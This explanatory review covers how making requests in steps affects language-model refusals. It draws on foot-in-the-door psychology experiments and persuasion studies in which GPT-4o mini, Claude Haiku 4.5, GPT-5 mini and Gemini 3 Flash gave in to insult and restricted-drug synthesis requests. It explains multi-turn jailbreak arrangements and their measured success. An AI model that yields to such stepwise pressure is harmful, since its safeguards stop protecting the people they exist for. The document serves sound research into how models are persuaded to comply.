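# Asking in steps or all at once: how the structure of a request changes whether language models comply

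## What is being compared when a request is made in steps or all at once?

Companies train chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer messages but refuse some requests. A request that a model refuses as an opening message sometimes succeeds after a smaller one. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, called the user a jerk 19% of the time when that was the first request, but every time when the user had first asked it to say "bozo", which it did.

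The request for "jerk" was the same in both cases, and only the text before it differed. The way a chat model produces a reply explains why only that text could matter.

### How a reply depends on the conversation

One user message together with the model's reply to it makes a turn. Write q_t for the user's message at turn t and r_t for the reply. Everything before turn t is the conversation history, H_(t-1), which consists of q_1, r_1 and so on up to q_(t-1), r_(t-1). The model M then works like this:

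r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

The model's reply depends on the new message and the conversation history, which is empty at the first turn. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) expresses this dependence as a probability. This is more exact because chat models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next.

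The model keeps nothing else from turn to turn. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed during a chat. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, which means the developer's software sends the whole history again with every new message. OpenAI likewise calls each generation request "independent and stateless". OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the earlier turns still go back into the model as input, and OpenAI bills for them as input.

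Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI lets developers pass that reasoning to later turns, where it becomes part of the history, H. Models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction (2025), notes that long conversations may need to be cut or summarised to fit, so late in a very long chat, H can be an edited version of what the two sides wrote.

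An earlier turn can affect a model's later response only through the text of the conversation. A person who has already said yes twice may be tired, fond of the person asking, or embarrassed to stop, whereas the model has only a transcript with two yeses in it. According to Anthropic's guide, a developer can even write Claude's earlier replies. Experimenters can therefore keep the last message fixed, change the history before it, and see how the response changes.

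### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which alone gives it no particular reason to refuse requests. It learns to refuse mostly in later training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI has done this. The model first imitates good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then produces its own answers, each of which is scored, and training shifts it toward answers that score well (reinforcement learning). Under the older approach, the model was trained to comply fully if the user's message seemed safe and to refuse if it seemed unsafe.

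Training a model to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse makes its response depend heavily on how a message is worded. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 giving a full technical answer to one message and refusing another that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the model's answer instead of classifying the request. Two graders rate the answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, so an unsafe answer earns nothing and a safe one earns more the more helpful it is. A polite refusal that suggests a good alternative counts as helpful. In a comparison of two models that differed only in this part of their training, the one trained with the newer method gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses,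 and about equally safe answers to plainly malicious ones.

The older method has a fairly obvious weakness when a request is made in steps, since no single step has to reveal what the user wants. Scoring the answer should help, but probably not completely, because a reply that is harmless by itself can still be part of something the model would have refused to write whole.

A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to produce something it was trained or instructed to refuse. By that definition, the "bozo" trick is a very mild jailbreak. Some of the requests that models refuse are harmless, so researchers can use those to study the effect.

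### Ways of arranging a request

The target request is the one whose acceptance or refusal a study measures. Several arrangements can lead up to it, and discussions of "multi-turn" jailbreaks often fail to distinguish them. The table uses the insult as the target throughout.

| Arrangement | What comes before the target request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ask | Nothing | The first message asks for "jerk" |
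| Foot-in-the-door | A smaller related request, which the model grants | "Bozo", then "jerk" |
| Door-in-the-face | A larger request, which the model refuses | A full page of abuse, then just "jerk" |
| Pressure after a refusal | The target request itself, which the model refuses | "Jerk", then "jerk" again with a plea or an argument |
| Warm-up | A harmless question, which the model answers | The origin of the word "jerk", then the request |
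| Splitting across conversations | Nothing that the model can see | One chat writes a sentence with a gap, another supplies the noun, and the user joins them |

Foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face are terms from social psychology. The history contains an agreement in the first and a refusal in the second, so there is little reason to expect a model to respond to them in the same way. Testing door-in-the-face requires an actual refusal, but Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, points out that earlier work had only reworded a single message. In the notation above, such a test has an empty history, so it is a direct ask with some rhetoric added.

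Pressure after a refusal resembles door-in-the-face, which also begins with a refusal. In door-in-the-face, the user then asks for something smaller, which at least looks like a concession, whereas a user applying pressure keeps arguing for the original request. Jordan cites work in which sustained arguing got past refusals.

The warm-up is a control. If any friendly exchange made a model more compliant, a foot-in-the-door result would be weak evidence that small requests in particular have this effect.

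Splitting a task across separate conversations is the odd one out. Each conversation starts with an empty history, so there is no earlier yes for the model to stay consistent with and no momentum of any kind. If splitting works, it works because each piece looks innocent to a model that sees only that piece. (Some chat products save notes about a user and feed them into new conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* counts such memory summaries as part of the model's input, and where they exist the conversations are no longer really separate.)

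### Measuring the difference

Because replies vary from run to run, a single conversation proves very little. Researchers run many and report the compliance rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the target request asks. The effect of the steps is then a subtraction:

effect = compliance rate after the steps − compliance rate for the direct ask

The unit is the percentage point. For the insult, 100 − 19 gives 81 points.

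Most studies average the effect over more than one target request. Suppose a study has two requests, A and B, and runs each ten times per condition. The model grants A twice when asked directly and seven times after the steps, a gain of 50 percentage points. It grants B six times when asked directly and five times after the steps, a loss of 10 points. The average effect is +20 points, which is a fair summary but doesn't show that the steps reduced compliance on B. Jordan's main experiment averages the effect this way over 60 requests, with ten trials of each per condition.

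The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. One of Jordan's nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, complied in 58.8% of direct asks, in 41.0% of trials after a warm-up, and in 43.3% after refusing a larger request. Door-in-the-face therefore seems to raise compliance by 2.3 points when compared with the warm-up, but lowers it by 15.5 points when compared with the direct ask. Only the second comparison shows whether a user would have done better to ask directly.

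A fair comparison also keeps the wording of the request constant. *Call Me A Jerk* tested seven persuasion techniques, each against its own control prompt without the technique. Across those seven controls, compliance with a request for the same insult ranged from 2% to 90%, depending on the surrounding sentences. A study that changed both the phrasing of the request and the number of steps could not separate their effects.

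When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually use another language model, called a judge model, to decide which ones count as compliance. Jordan used two judges for each tested model, both from other model families. Each judge labelled a reply as complied, partial, refused or asking for clarification, and a trial counted as compliance only if both chose "complied". A person also labelled 100 replies blind and agreed with the judges on 91% of those where the two judges agreed with each other. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, graded replies as no, partial or full compliance because newer models often hedge. Their judge's ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Because such different rules can give different rates for the same replies, it is safer to rely on differences within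 one study than to compare raw rates from two.

### Willingness and recognition

In the insult experiment, as in Jordan's experiments, the final message is word for word the same in both conditions. The model receives the whole request both times, so if the compliance rate changes, something in the earlier conversation made the model more or less likely to comply, rather than softer wording in the request. This is altered willingness, where "willing" describes only what the model tends to do and doesn't imply that it wants anything.

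In other studies, no message states the target in full. In a harmless example, a user might describe their own bad habits and ask for a summary, then a shorter one, then a blunter one, and finally ask the model to put it in the second person. The last reply amounts to "you're a jerk", although no message asked for an insult and the final one, read alone, asks only for a change in grammar.

A model that refuses the direct request but goes along with this sequence may have become more willing along the way, or it may never have recognised that it was writing an insult. The compliance rate is the same either way. Judging is also harder when the target is spread over several turns, because the judge has to compare the reply with a goal that the model never saw. Jordan's judges saw only the final request and the reply, which works when the final request contains the whole target.

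Changing a model's willingness to comply is closer to persuasion, while keeping it from recognizing what is being asked is closer to concealment. Suppose a customer talks one clerk into waiving a fee, and another clerk signs one page of a contract without seeing the others. The clerks have made different mistakes, and advice to stand firm would help only the first.

Even with identical wording, a request may mean something different when it follows an earlier one. After "bozo", a request for "jerk" may read as the next move in a game. The model would then be responding to a changed meaning rather than giving way on the same request. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads.

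There is some reason to think that this can work. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, encodes harmfulness and refusal separately. The harmfulness signal separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very clearly, with the two groups' averages about five standard deviations apart. It was also nearly perpendicular to the refusal signal, with a cosine of 0.16 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical in direction). So a model could in principle encode that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. However, models differ in what they base refusal on. Of the four compared, two based it on harm in particular and one on broader moral content, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

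*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, explains why the difference matters in practice. If the model still represents the harm but fails to act on it, the link between recognising harm and refusing needs repair. If the representation has degraded, the model needs more or better safety data. Refusal rates cannot show which has happened. The study tried to find out with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from the model's activations, but withdrew the attempt.

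## What do experiments on people show about small requests before large ones?

The practice of making a small request before a large one gets its name, "foot-in-the-door", from *Compliance without Pressure* (1966), in which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported two experiments on residents of Palo Alto, California. In both, a control group heard only a large request, and other groups heard something smaller first.

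### The household inventory and the yard sign

In one experiment, a caller from a "California Consumers' Group" phoned housewives picked at random from the telephone directory. The large request was to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products. Some of the women had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. Freedman and Fraser added two more conditions to test whether hearing of the group, or agreeing without doing anything, was enough. In one, the caller only described the group and its survey. In the other, the woman agreed to answer questions, but the caller then said he was just lining up respondents.

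The other experiment used every third or fourth home on a set of residential blocks. The large request was to keep a big, badly lettered safe-driving sign, which would hide most of the house, in the front yard for seven to ten days. Two weeks earlier, different researchers had made a small request of four of the five groups, either to sign a petition or to display a three-inch sign, about safe driving or keeping California beautiful. The researchers making the large request didn't know which small request, if any, a household had received.

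| Large request | What came first | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Household inventory | Nothing | 22.2% |
| Household inventory | A description of the organisation | 27.8% |
| Household inventory | Agreeing to a survey that never took place | 33.3% |
| Household inventory | Answering the survey | 52.8% |
| Yard sign | Nothing | 16.7% |
| Yard sign | Request to sign a petition on keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
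| Yard sign | Request to display a small sign on keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Yard sign | Request to sign a petition on safe driving | 47.8% |
| Yard sign | Request to display a small sign on safe driving | 76.0% |

Answering the soap questions raised compliance by about 31 percentage points. Hearing about the organisation, or merely agreeing to the survey, made no statistically significant difference, so familiarity with the caller can't explain much of the result. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) reprints the yard-sign figures from the original paper. Compliance rose by 59 points when the small favour matched the large one in both topic and type, and by about 31 points when it matched in only one respect or neither. Those groups had 19 to 25 people each, so one household changes a group's rate by four or five points, and the exact size of the largest gain is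 unreliable.

Freedman and Fraser calculated the 52.8% from everyone they had approached with the small request, including those who refused it. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, points this out because textbook accounts tend to skip it. Only about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap survey, and nobody who refused it later agreed to the inventory. The rate among the women who agreed to the survey must therefore have been about 79%.

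Comparing that 79% with the control group's 22.2% would be a mistake, though, because the control group still includes people who would have refused the soap survey. Counting the people who refused the survey in the two-step group keeps the groups comparable. It also gives a more useful figure for someone planning to ask in two steps, who doesn't know in advance who will grant the small favour.

The yard-sign paper doesn't report how many people agreed to the small request, only that the rate did not differ much between groups. A psychology textbook from W. W. Norton nevertheless says that "virtually all" of the residents accepted the small sign. The experiment therefore shows the effect of receiving a small request, but the published figures can't show how much of that effect depends on agreeing to it.

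### How well the effect has held up

Many later experiments, often involving charities, found an effect in the same direction. Dolinski describes one in which residents of a small town accepted stickers about caring for people with cancer, and the next day gave more generously to a cancer collection than other residents did. In his own experiment from 2000, trying to help was apparently enough to produce the effect, even though the first request was impossible to fulfil. A man asked passers-by the way to a street that did not exist in that city, and nearly everyone said they didn't know. A hundred metres further on, a woman with a heavy bag asked them to watch it for a few minutes. 58% of them agreed, compared with 34% of people who had not been asked for directions.

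The average effect across the literature is much smaller than the effect found in 1966. The phi coefficient, a common measure of effect size for yes-or-no outcomes, can be read like a correlation, where 0 means the first request made no difference and 1 means it fully determined whether people complied. Comparing the group first asked to display the small safe-driving sign with the control group gives a phi of about 0.59. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) notes that meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, tend to report low effect sizes, and that no later study has found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

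Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household inventory experiment in Poland and Ukraine, once in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine and failed in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance also fell between the two dates, which makes the results harder to interpret. If hardly anyone will let a group of strange men go through their cupboards, answering a soap survey first can do little to change that, and the technique may still work with milder requests. Macmillan Learning makes much the same point, asking what woman today would agree to such a visit on the basis of a phone call. Still, a robust effect should survive a change of country better than this one did. The door-in-the-face technique has replicated better. *Does social psychology persist over half a century* reports compliance rates about as high as those in the original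 1975 study.

### When the same person asks again at once

In the 1966 experiments, days or weeks separated the two requests, and in the yard-sign study a different person made the second one. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied both the delay and the requester. People in four experimental groups agreed to a small request, then heard a larger one either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. A control group heard only the larger request.

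Three of the four groups complied more often than the control group. The exception was the group in which the same person made the larger request without delay, and there compliance fell below the control group's level. That requester would have done better to ask directly. (It is also the arrangement closest to a chat, where one user asks for one thing after another.)

The meta-analyses that Dolinski summarises gave no reason to expect this. They found that the technique works whether one person or two make the requests, and that the length of the delay matters relatively little. But averages over many studies can hide a combination that works badly, because the average for same-requester studies includes both those with a long delay and those with no delay.

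In other studies, the same person made both requests in one encounter and got high rates of agreement. A French team led by Nicolas Guéguen had a young woman stop men in the street and ask them to take home a 45-question survey about food. Of those who heard only this request, 30% agreed. Other men first answered eight quick questions about odd jobs around the house. When nearly everyone would answer no to these questions, 60% agreed to take the survey, and when nearly everyone would answer yes, over 83% did. Dolinski criticizes the study for reporting who agreed to fill in the survey but not who sent it back, although the men had stamped envelopes, and for not including a group that answered questions calling for something other than yes or no. Even so, a doubling of the rate is hard to reconcile with a general rule that immediate second requests backfire. It is safer to conclude from Chartrand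 and colleagues only that such requests can backfire.

### Six explanations and their predictions

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews the research and identifies six psychological processes that a small request may trigger: self-perception, attribution, consistency, commitment, conformity and reactance. Burger argues that their combined effects can explain why the technique increased compliance in some studies but had no effect or reduced it in others. That may well be right, but six processes, some raising compliance and others lowering it, can be fitted to almost any result after the fact. They are more useful when each is considered separately and used to make a specific prediction.

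Freedman and Fraser favoured self-perception as the explanation, and psychologists still invoke it most often. The theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the years after their paper, holds that people sometimes infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an observer would. Someone who signs a petition without being pushed may conclude that they are someone who supports good causes. The later request then suits this new view of themselves, whoever makes it. This fits the long delays and changes of requester in the early experiments very well. Researchers can test the theory by checking whether granting the small request changes how people describe themselves, and whether the people who change most are the ones who grant the large request.

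Tests of that prediction have produced conflicting results. Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) had participants spend five to ten minutes helping to prepare an experiment, then fill in a questionnaire that measured, among other things, how altruistic they thought they were, and then consider a much more time-consuming request. As expected, helping led some participants to see themselves as more altruistic and increased compliance with the large request. But the participants who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely than the control group to comply. The extra compliance came from people whose view of themselves had not changed.

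Burger and Caldwell (2003) found stronger support for the theory in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*. Participants signed a petition about homelessness, and some were also told that they were helpful people. Those told this rated themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often for a food drive two days later. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, supported the idea that the change in self-image produced the change in compliance.

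Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, objects to this theory because people receive many other requests between the small one and the large one. Twelve students who kept a diary of every request made of them over four days recorded an average of 9.3 a day and granted 76% of them. Another twelve, who sent a text message after each request instead, reported 11.8 a day and granted 62%. At that rate, the residents of Palo Alto would have received well over a hundred other requests in the two weeks between the small sign and the large one, and refused many of them. If each yes made people think themselves more helpful and each no less so, the experimenter's small favour should have had little effect among so many others. As Dolinski puts it, the theory requires participants to spend the interval in a freezer. He also suspects that filling in a questionnaire about altruism may itself cause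 the self-reflection it is supposed to detect.

The sample of two dozen Polish students is small, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact count. Dolinski's book proposes a revised explanation, in which people may grant easy requests automatically and think about themselves only when a difficult one arrives. They would then look back for something similar and remember having said yes. This would explain the especially high compliance when both requests concerned a safe-driving sign. It explains less well why compliance also rose by 31 points after a petition about California's beauty, which had little in common with the yard sign.

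Attribution, the reason people find for their own agreement, is closely tied to self-perception. If there is an obvious outside reason, such as money, they don't need to conclude anything about their character. Paying for the first favour should therefore weaken the effect, and it does. In an experiment by Miron Zuckerman and colleagues (1979), which Dolinski's book describes, callers asked people to take part in a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had helped for nothing, 64.3% agreed, compared with 45% of a control group and 33.3% of those offered money. Burger and Caldwell likewise found that people who got $1 for signing the petition rated themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers did and volunteered less often for the food drive.

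The paid group's 33.3% doesn't quite fit the theory. If payment only prevented people from drawing a conclusion about themselves, the paid group should have been near the control group's 45%, not 12 points below it. Perhaps they had learned to expect payment for this kind of request. In that case, the comparison between paid and unpaid groups would exaggerate how much self-perception contributes.

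Consistency is the wish to act in line with what one has done before. A person can feel it without forming any new belief about their own character. If it explains why people agree to a large request after a small one, the effect should be larger in people who care more about being consistent. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1995) measured this preference with a questionnaire. They later phoned the participants, asked some of them three quick questions about television, and then asked everyone to answer 50 questions. Among people with a high preference for consistency, 66% agreed after the quick questions, compared with 50% of those who heard only the large request. Among people with a low preference, the rates were 68% and 71%, so the small request did not increase agreement.

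A study of children by Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) fits the same idea, if we assume that children under seven can't yet use their past behaviour as a guide to how they will act. The children first donated one of six toy coupons to poor children. A day or two later, they chose between playing and sorting coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier donation made no difference to five- and six-year-olds, had a borderline effect on the middle age group, and had a clear effect on ten- and eleven-year-olds. The study can't tell us whether consistency or self-perception explains the effect, because both require the same mental skill.

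Commitment, unlike consistency, requires something like a pledge to a cause or a person. If commitment explains the effect, a promise should increase later compliance even before anyone carries it out. The household inventory experiment offers little support for this, since 33.3% of the women who had only agreed to the soap survey complied, not significantly more than in the control group. A pledge to a particular person also can't explain why the technique works when a stranger makes the second request.

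Conformity means doing what others do. If it affects later compliance, people should comply more after hearing that most others grant the small request, and less after hearing that few do. In the household inventory experiment, the women got a phone call about soap and, as far as the descriptions show, heard nothing about how other women had answered. Conformity may strengthen or weaken the effect when people know how others responded, but it seems unlikely to explain the original result.

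Reactance is the only one of the six that mainly works against the requester. People who feel pushed tend to resist, sometimes by doing the opposite. A second, larger request from the same person a moment after the first looks very much like a push, so reactance predicts the drop that Chartrand and colleagues observed. The compliance rates are also compatible with people thinking that one favour for this person was enough.

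Experiments with strangers and long delays may measure something different from those with one requester and no pause. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, presents data suggesting two separate foot-in-the-door strategies, each with its own mechanism. If so, that could explain why the search for a single process behind all the results has gone badly.

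### Raising the price after a yes

Commitment has better support from a related technique called the low-ball, in which a person agrees to something at one price and then learns that the price is higher. For example, a car buyer settles on a figure, and the salesperson then claims to discover that the car will cost $500 more. The buyer has already agreed to buy the car and would have to back out, whereas in a foot-in-the-door sequence the small favour is over by the time the large request arrives.

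*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published studies. In the low-ball groups, 53.7% of participants agreed to the more demanding request, compared with 32.6% in the control groups, which heard only that request. The phi coefficient was 0.21, roughly a third of the value for the small safe-driving sign in 1966. The rate of agreement was about 1.6 times as high in the low-ball groups, and the odds of agreeing (the number who agreed divided by the number who refused) were 2.41 times as high. Burger and Caputo searched only published articles in English, so if journals preferred successful experiments, the true average effect is lower.

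The size of the increase matters a good deal. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) sought $2 donations to a cancer charity but asked some people for a smaller sum first. When that sum was $1.50, 40.5% gave $2, compared with 26.3% of a control group asked for $2 from the start. The figure fell to 18.9% when the first request was for $1, and to 10.8% when it was for 50 cents. Burger and Caputo found the same pattern across a wider set of studies. In the five studies where the final cost was at least 1.5 times the initial cost, the low-ball groups complied less often than the control groups (27.6% against 35.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

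Large jumps may provoke reactance. They may also make the new price look bad compared with the old one, which serves as an anchor. No experiment had tested either idea directly. Whichever is correct, agreeing to a small price doesn't make someone more willing to accept every larger one.

Unlike the foot-in-the-door effect, the low-ball effect shrinks or disappears when a different person announces the worse terms, as two experiments by Burger and Richard Petty (1981) showed. This suggests that people feel obligated to the person they made the promise to. People also comply less if the requester interrupts them before they can say yes aloud. They may feel more bound by a promise they have spoken, or they may worry about looking insincere if they withdraw it. Burger and Caputo conclude that commitment to the action, commitment to the person and concern about appearances probably all play a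 part, but that there isn't enough evidence to separate them.

### Shocks in small steps

The obedience studies that Stanley Milgram began in the 1960s used a much longer sequence of requests. Participants believed they were helping with research on punishment and learning. An experimenter told them to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and going up by 15 volts each time. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. Under some conditions, most of them went up to 450 volts. According to Dolinski, hardly anyone who hears about the study can imagine doing the same.

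Increasing the shocks in small steps gives participants a reason to continue that they would not have if they were ordered to deliver 450 volts at once. A person who has just given 150 volts would have to explain, at least to themselves, why 165 is unacceptable. Dolinski, citing a 1981 paper by Gilbert, describes a similar escalation in new totalitarian regimes, which rarely demand extremely immoral acts at first and raise their demands over time.

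Milgram's studies can't show how much the steps contributed to obedience, though, because they had no comparison group that was ordered to give 450 volts as the first shock. Pressure from an experimenter in authority who told participants to go on might have produced a good deal of obedience without any steps. That pressure probably also explains why the same person could make demand after demand without a pause and keep most participants going, even though Chartrand and colleagues found that one immediate second request could backfire.

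Milgram's finding that people obey has held up better than the household inventory effect. PsyPost's *Conducting the Milgram experiment in Poland, psychologists show people still obey* (2017) describes a replication in which psychologists at SWPS University used a modern version of his procedure and got results similar to those of 50 years earlier. The replication doesn't clarify how much the steps contributed to that obedience.

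### Does acting against one's views change them?

Cognitive dissonance is another possible explanation for why people keep going. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their beliefs, and can relieve the discomfort by changing their beliefs to match their actions. Someone who has given a few shocks might therefore come to find them less objectionable. The change should be larger when the person felt free to refuse, because someone who was ordered to act has an excuse.

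A standard test of dissonance theory is the induced-compliance experiment, in which participants write an essay against their own opinion. Researchers tell some participants that the choice is theirs (high choice) and give others no real option (low choice). The theory predicts that the high-choice group will move further toward the position in the essay. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) reports such an experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. There was no significant difference in attitude between the two groups.

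People in a third group wrote an essay on a neutral subject, and their attitudes differed from those of people who had argued against their own view. So writing against their own view seems to have had some effect on people's attitudes, while the freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. The essay could have this effect without causing any discomfort, for instance if people find some of the arguments they have to think up persuasive.

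The study drew several published commentaries, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) responds on behalf of the replication team. It discusses explanations for the null result that arose after the results were in. One is that the instructions about choice may not have worked as intended. If the low-choice participants still felt free to refuse, the two groups were in much the same position and the study did not properly test the theory. The paper also examines the wider dissonance literature and finds that many studies had too few participants to detect the effects reliably and that researchers made little use of open-science practices such as sharing data. It concludes that there are substantial concerns about the reliability of the induced-compliance experiment.

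The failure is also a problem for self-perception theory. Bem proposed the theory as another explanation for dissonance findings, and it too predicts that people draw conclusions about themselves mainly when they have no outside reason for what they did. The best remaining evidence for this in foot-in-the-door research is that payment weakens the effect, but the experiments that found this were far smaller than the one in 39 laboratories.

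## How much more often do language models comply after a smaller related request?

Small samples make much of the research on people hard to interpret. A conversation with a language model costs little to run and can always start from an empty history, so researchers can put the same request to the same model thousands of times. A team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has done this twice, first with one small OpenAI model and then with three newer models from different companies. The team includes Robert Cialdini, who tested whether people with a strong preference for consistency are easier to persuade in steps.

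Both studies covered seven principles of persuasion from Cialdini's work on people. Only commitment, which the team tested with a foot-in-the-door sequence, concerns requests in steps. The other six rely mainly on what the user says around the target request, for example that an expert sent them or that time is short.

### One small model and two requests

In the 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini two target requests: to call the user a jerk, and to explain how to make a restricted drug. Each of the seven principles had a treatment prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. In the treatment prompt for authority, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model's help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. The team ran each of the 28 combinations of request, principle and prompt version 1,000 times, for a total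 of 28,000 conversations.

Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the treatment prompts. Commitment was the only principle that raised compliance with both requests to 100%, from 18.8% for the insult and 0.7% for the drug request. (The two starting rates average about 10%, so the team's summary gives the effect of commitment as 10% to 100%.) GPT-4o mini almost always refused the drug request when asked directly, but it complied in all 1,000 conversations after granting one smaller request.

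A single message with no intended persuasion could get almost as much compliance as the two-step sequence, depending on its wording. Across the seven control prompts for the drug request, compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The highest rate came from the control for liking, which the team wrote to leave out flattery of the model. GPT-4o mini's refusal of this request was evidently easy to overcome, and making a smaller request first was only one of several ways to do so.

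With 1,000 conversations per combination, chance variation hardly matters. But the study used only two target requests, and its results may not hold for others. The team therefore tested three more insults and two more drugs in another 70,000 conversations. The average gain across all seven principles fell from 39 points to 28. Commitment still raised compliance most reliably, while the order of the other six principles changed between analyses. In a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the conversations. In the rest, compliance was already so high, or stayed so low, that the wording made little difference.

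### Three reasoning models and six substances

In the second study, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2026, Meincke and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which wrote out reasoning before they answered. According to Jordan, the team preregistered the study, meaning that it recorded its plan in advance.

This time every target request was for help with making a regulated substance. The team took candidates from the US federal drug schedules and the Drug Enforcement Administration's list of regulated chemicals, and grouped them by pharmacological category. They then ran a pilot to measure how often models complied with a request for each candidate. From each of six categories, they chose one substance for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The experiment combined three models, six substances, seven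 principles and two versions of each prompt, with 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations, or 126,000 in total.

On the judge model's three-level scale, partial compliance meant naming ingredients but leaving out key details, such as quantities, and full compliance meant giving a substantive method with those details. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, describes the published rates as covering compliance "in some capacity". The rates therefore include partial answers, so a rate of 83% doesn't mean that 83% of the replies were usable instructions.

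The judge's grades had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of human raters in a random sample of 70 conversations. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. That is enough agreement to compare groups of thousands of replies, provided the judge makes the same kinds of error in both groups, but the judge still grades a fair number of individual replies wrongly.

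The table sets the two studies side by side. The 2025 figures are averages of the insult and the drug request.

| Principle | What the treatment adds | 2025 control | 2025 treatment | 2026 control | 2026 treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A smaller request, already granted | 10% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Authority | An expert's backing | 18% | 84% | 25% | 35% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 64% | 75% | 19% | 26% |
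| Reciprocity | A bigger favour done for the model | 49% | 57% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Little time left | 31% | 81% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 46% | 57% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family tie or similar bond | 16% | 50% | 23% | 45% |

In 2026 the overall compliance rate rose 16 percentage points, from 35.3% to 51.3%. That is an increase by a factor of 1.45 in the rate and about 1.9 in the odds, although Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, described it as more than doubling the odds of compliance.

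Commitment supplied about a third of the total effect with a seventh of the conversations. It raised compliance by 36 points, out of 110 when the gains for all seven principles are added together. The other six raised compliance by an average of 12 points, from about 34% in the control conversations to 46% in the treatment conversations. Commitment's share was also about a third in 2025, when it raised compliance by 90 points and the other six principles raised it by an average of 30.

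The commitment control was the target request with nothing before it, so its 47% is the compliance rate for a direct request. Every other principle was tested on the same models and substances, so its treatment rate can be compared with that 47% too. Authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) and unity (45%) all fell below it. Those four principles raised compliance only relative to their control prompts, which had themselves lowered it. Only commitment, social proof and scarcity beat the direct request, and commitment did so by the widest margin. The average treatment rate was 51.3%, about four points above the rate for the direct request.

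### What the commitment control lacks

The controls for the other six principles closely resemble their treatments, often differing by a few words, but the commitment treatment contains an extra turn that its control lacks. The gain of 36 points could therefore have at least three causes. Models might comply more after answering any question. The first answer, which deals with a similar problem, might serve as a template for the second. Or, as the name "commitment" implies, having granted a related request might make models more likely to grant another.

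The 2025 study allows a rough check on the first possibility, because its scarcity prompts also used two turns. The user asked for help, claiming to have either 60 seconds or unlimited time, and the model offered it before the user made the target request. In the unlimited-time version, GPT-4o mini gave the insult in 13.2% of conversations, compared with 18.8% for the direct ask, so the earlier offer of help evidently didn't make the insult more likely. For the drug request, however, compliance was 47.9% in the unlimited-time version and 0.7% for the direct ask. The extra turn may have caused that difference, but the prompts also differed in wording. In the 2026 study, which tested three models, Jordan's harmless warm-up question reduced GPT-5 mini's compliance with a different kind of request from 46.0% to 11.5%.

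The reciprocity prompts of 2026 bear on the second possibility. In both versions, the user supplied notes on an easier related substance and then made the target request. The versions differed only in how much effort the user claimed to have put into the notes. The conversation therefore contained the sort of material that the model writes itself in the commitment condition, yet compliance was 24% in one version and 31% in the other, compared with 47% for a direct ask. Related material was clearly not enough by itself to raise compliance. It is harder to say whether it matters that the model wrote the material, because the reciprocity prompts differed from the commitment prompts in other ways too.

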